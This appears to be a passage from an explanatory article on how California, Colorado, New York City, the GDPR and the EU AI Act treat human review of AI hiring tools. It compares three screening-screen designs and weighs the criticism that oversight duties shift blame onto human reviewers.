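A reviewer has to meet all three conditions. An experienced recruiter with full authority who looks only at the score fails the second. A reviewer who reads carefully but mistakes a fit score for a chance of success arguably fails the first, so employers have a legal reason to label their numbers clearly.

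If nobody meets the conditions, the employer has to give notice before using the tool and explain its role to people who ask. It generally also has to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. That could exempt many screening tools from the requirement applicants would value most. The regulations also leave out businesses that fall below all of the state's thresholds for revenue and data use.

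A separate set of California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, applies discrimination law to tools that merely "facilitate" human decisions. A recruiter's involvement may take a tool outside the privacy rules, but it doesn't protect the employer from a discrimination claim.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by limiting the decision-maker's choices.

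The law also defines "meaningful human review", which a person can request after an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the output.

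*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes and explains the detailed rules that the state's Attorney General adopted on 19 November. If an employer looks at a rank, score or recommendation before or during a hiring decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence about the decision-maker, for example that she independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

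The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Decisions that went against the software also count as evidence in the employer's favour. This is reasonable, but it could encourage employers to override the software a few times just to have examples on file, and an override rate alone doesn't prove independent judgement.

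The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. An AI summary of an interview could therefore be exempt, even though a hiring manager who reads only the summary, not the transcript, may depend on the software as much as one who reads a score.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement is uncertain. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Staney wrote on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. LawFuel describes the order as a stay of Colorado's original 2024 law, which the new one has replaced, so the order may not protect employers.

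The Attorney General's office has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

### Three screens, tested

Consider how these tests would apply to three screens.

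- **One name.** The screen shows "Recommended: A" and an accept button. Refusing requires a written reason. The manager accepts without opening any files.
- **Ranked list.** The software ranks 200 applicants. The recruiter reads the top 20 files, finds enough good people and rejects the other 180 unopened.
- **Unordered set.** The software suggests A, B and C in random order. The manager reads the full files of all five applicants and can choose anyone.

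The table gives the likely results. They are readings of the legal texts, and a court could disagree.

| Test | One name | Ranked list | Unordered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR and UK law: is a person meaningfully involved? | No | Not for the 180 | Yes |
| California: does the reviewer meet all three conditions? | No | Not for the 180 | Yes, if she understands the output |
| New York City: does the tool stay below "substantially assist or replace"? | No | Not for the 180 | Probably |
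| Colorado: can the employer rebut the presumption? | No | Not for the 180 | Probably, with records |
| EU AI Act: can the overseer interpret and override the output? | Override yes, interpretation doubtful | Override yes, interpretation unclear | Probably, with training |

The manager who is shown one name has the authority to reject it, so her decision meets the part of each test that concerns formal power. It fails because she considered only the recommendation. If she had read all five files before clicking "accept", her decision could have passed the GDPR and California tests with the same screen.

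The employer would struggle to prove that the manager had considered the recommendations she accepted, because the form asks for a reason only when she rejects one. The accepted recommendations are also the decisions the employer is most likely to have to defend. Asking for a short reason in both cases would fix this, although a manager in a hurry could paste the same sentence every time.

The ranked list is harder to judge because the recruiter read 20 of the 200 files. She was probably meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 20 people, but nobody looked at anything except rank for the other 180. The employer's best argument, that a person decided to stop at 20, will probably fail under the GDPR because Article 22 gives its right to each individual and she made no individual decision about any of the 180. The article's text doesn't settle the question, however.

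If the recruiter had instead read only the first 20 applications in order of arrival, the software would not have evaluated anyone, and most of these rules wouldn't apply. The other 180 applicants would have had no more human attention, and would arguably have been rejected for a less sensible reason. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications would help an employer find the software's mistakes, but applicants outside the sample would still be rejected because of their rank.

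The unordered set does best, mainly because the manager reads everyone's file. If she reads only the files of A, B and C, then D and E are in the same position as the 180. If the form also prevents her from choosing D or E, the software has excluded them, which Colorado's law covers as "constraining" a decision. Even in its best version, the set is a recommendation she saw, so Colorado's presumption applies and the employer needs a record of her review.

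In New York, the legal result depends on whether the reviewer gave more weight to a candidate's being among the AI's three suggestions than to anything she read, and she may not know whether she did.

### Does oversight protect applicants or the employer?

Critics object that a duty to oversee software can leave the reviewer taking the blame for its errors. Suppose a tool underrates people with overseas degrees, and a recruiter approves its rejections after spending 20 seconds on each. She sees one application at a time, so she has little chance of noticing the pattern. When a rejected applicant complains, the vendor can reply that its customers make the decisions, and the employer can point to the log, which shows that the recruiter approved the rejection.

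Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in a 2022 paper about government algorithms. Green argued that people generally can't perform the oversight that policies demand, and that requiring it makes flawed software look safer than it is. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this criticism to the AI Act and favours Green's alternative of institutional oversight. Under that alternative, the organisation would have to justify using the software and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. A private employer has no electorate. The nearest equivalent may be its workers' representatives, whom Article 26 entitles to information but not to a veto.

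The problem is worse where human involvement removes a decision from the law's scope. Under the GDPR, an applicant rejected by software alone can have a right to human intervention. If a recruiter glances at the file before the rejection, and a court accepts that as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses that right even though the glance may have helped them very little.

These laws don't place the duty of oversight on the reviewer alone. The AI Act requires suppliers to build systems that people can oversee, and employers to give reviewers training, authority and support. In discrimination cases, Colorado's law divides liability between the developer and the employer according to each one's share of the fault, and generally voids contracts that shift liability for one party's own conduct to the other. None of these provisions prevents an employer from blaming or disciplining a recruiter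 internally.

Removing the human wouldn't help applicants, because someone refused a job or promotion needs a person with the power to reconsider. Institutional oversight can work alongside this individual review. Bias audits like New York's can reveal patterns across many applicants, and a recruiter can notice that the software has missed one applicant's nursing licence.

The objection is therefore strongest against employers that treat the reviewer as a safeguard without checking which errors she can detect. An employer can test this by placing 40 files with known errors among the ordinary ones. If reviewers catch ten, they miss three-quarters of the errors. The employer then has to give them more time or better evidence, or correct the software. It can hardly blame a recruiter for missing the kind of error that most reviewers missed in its own test.
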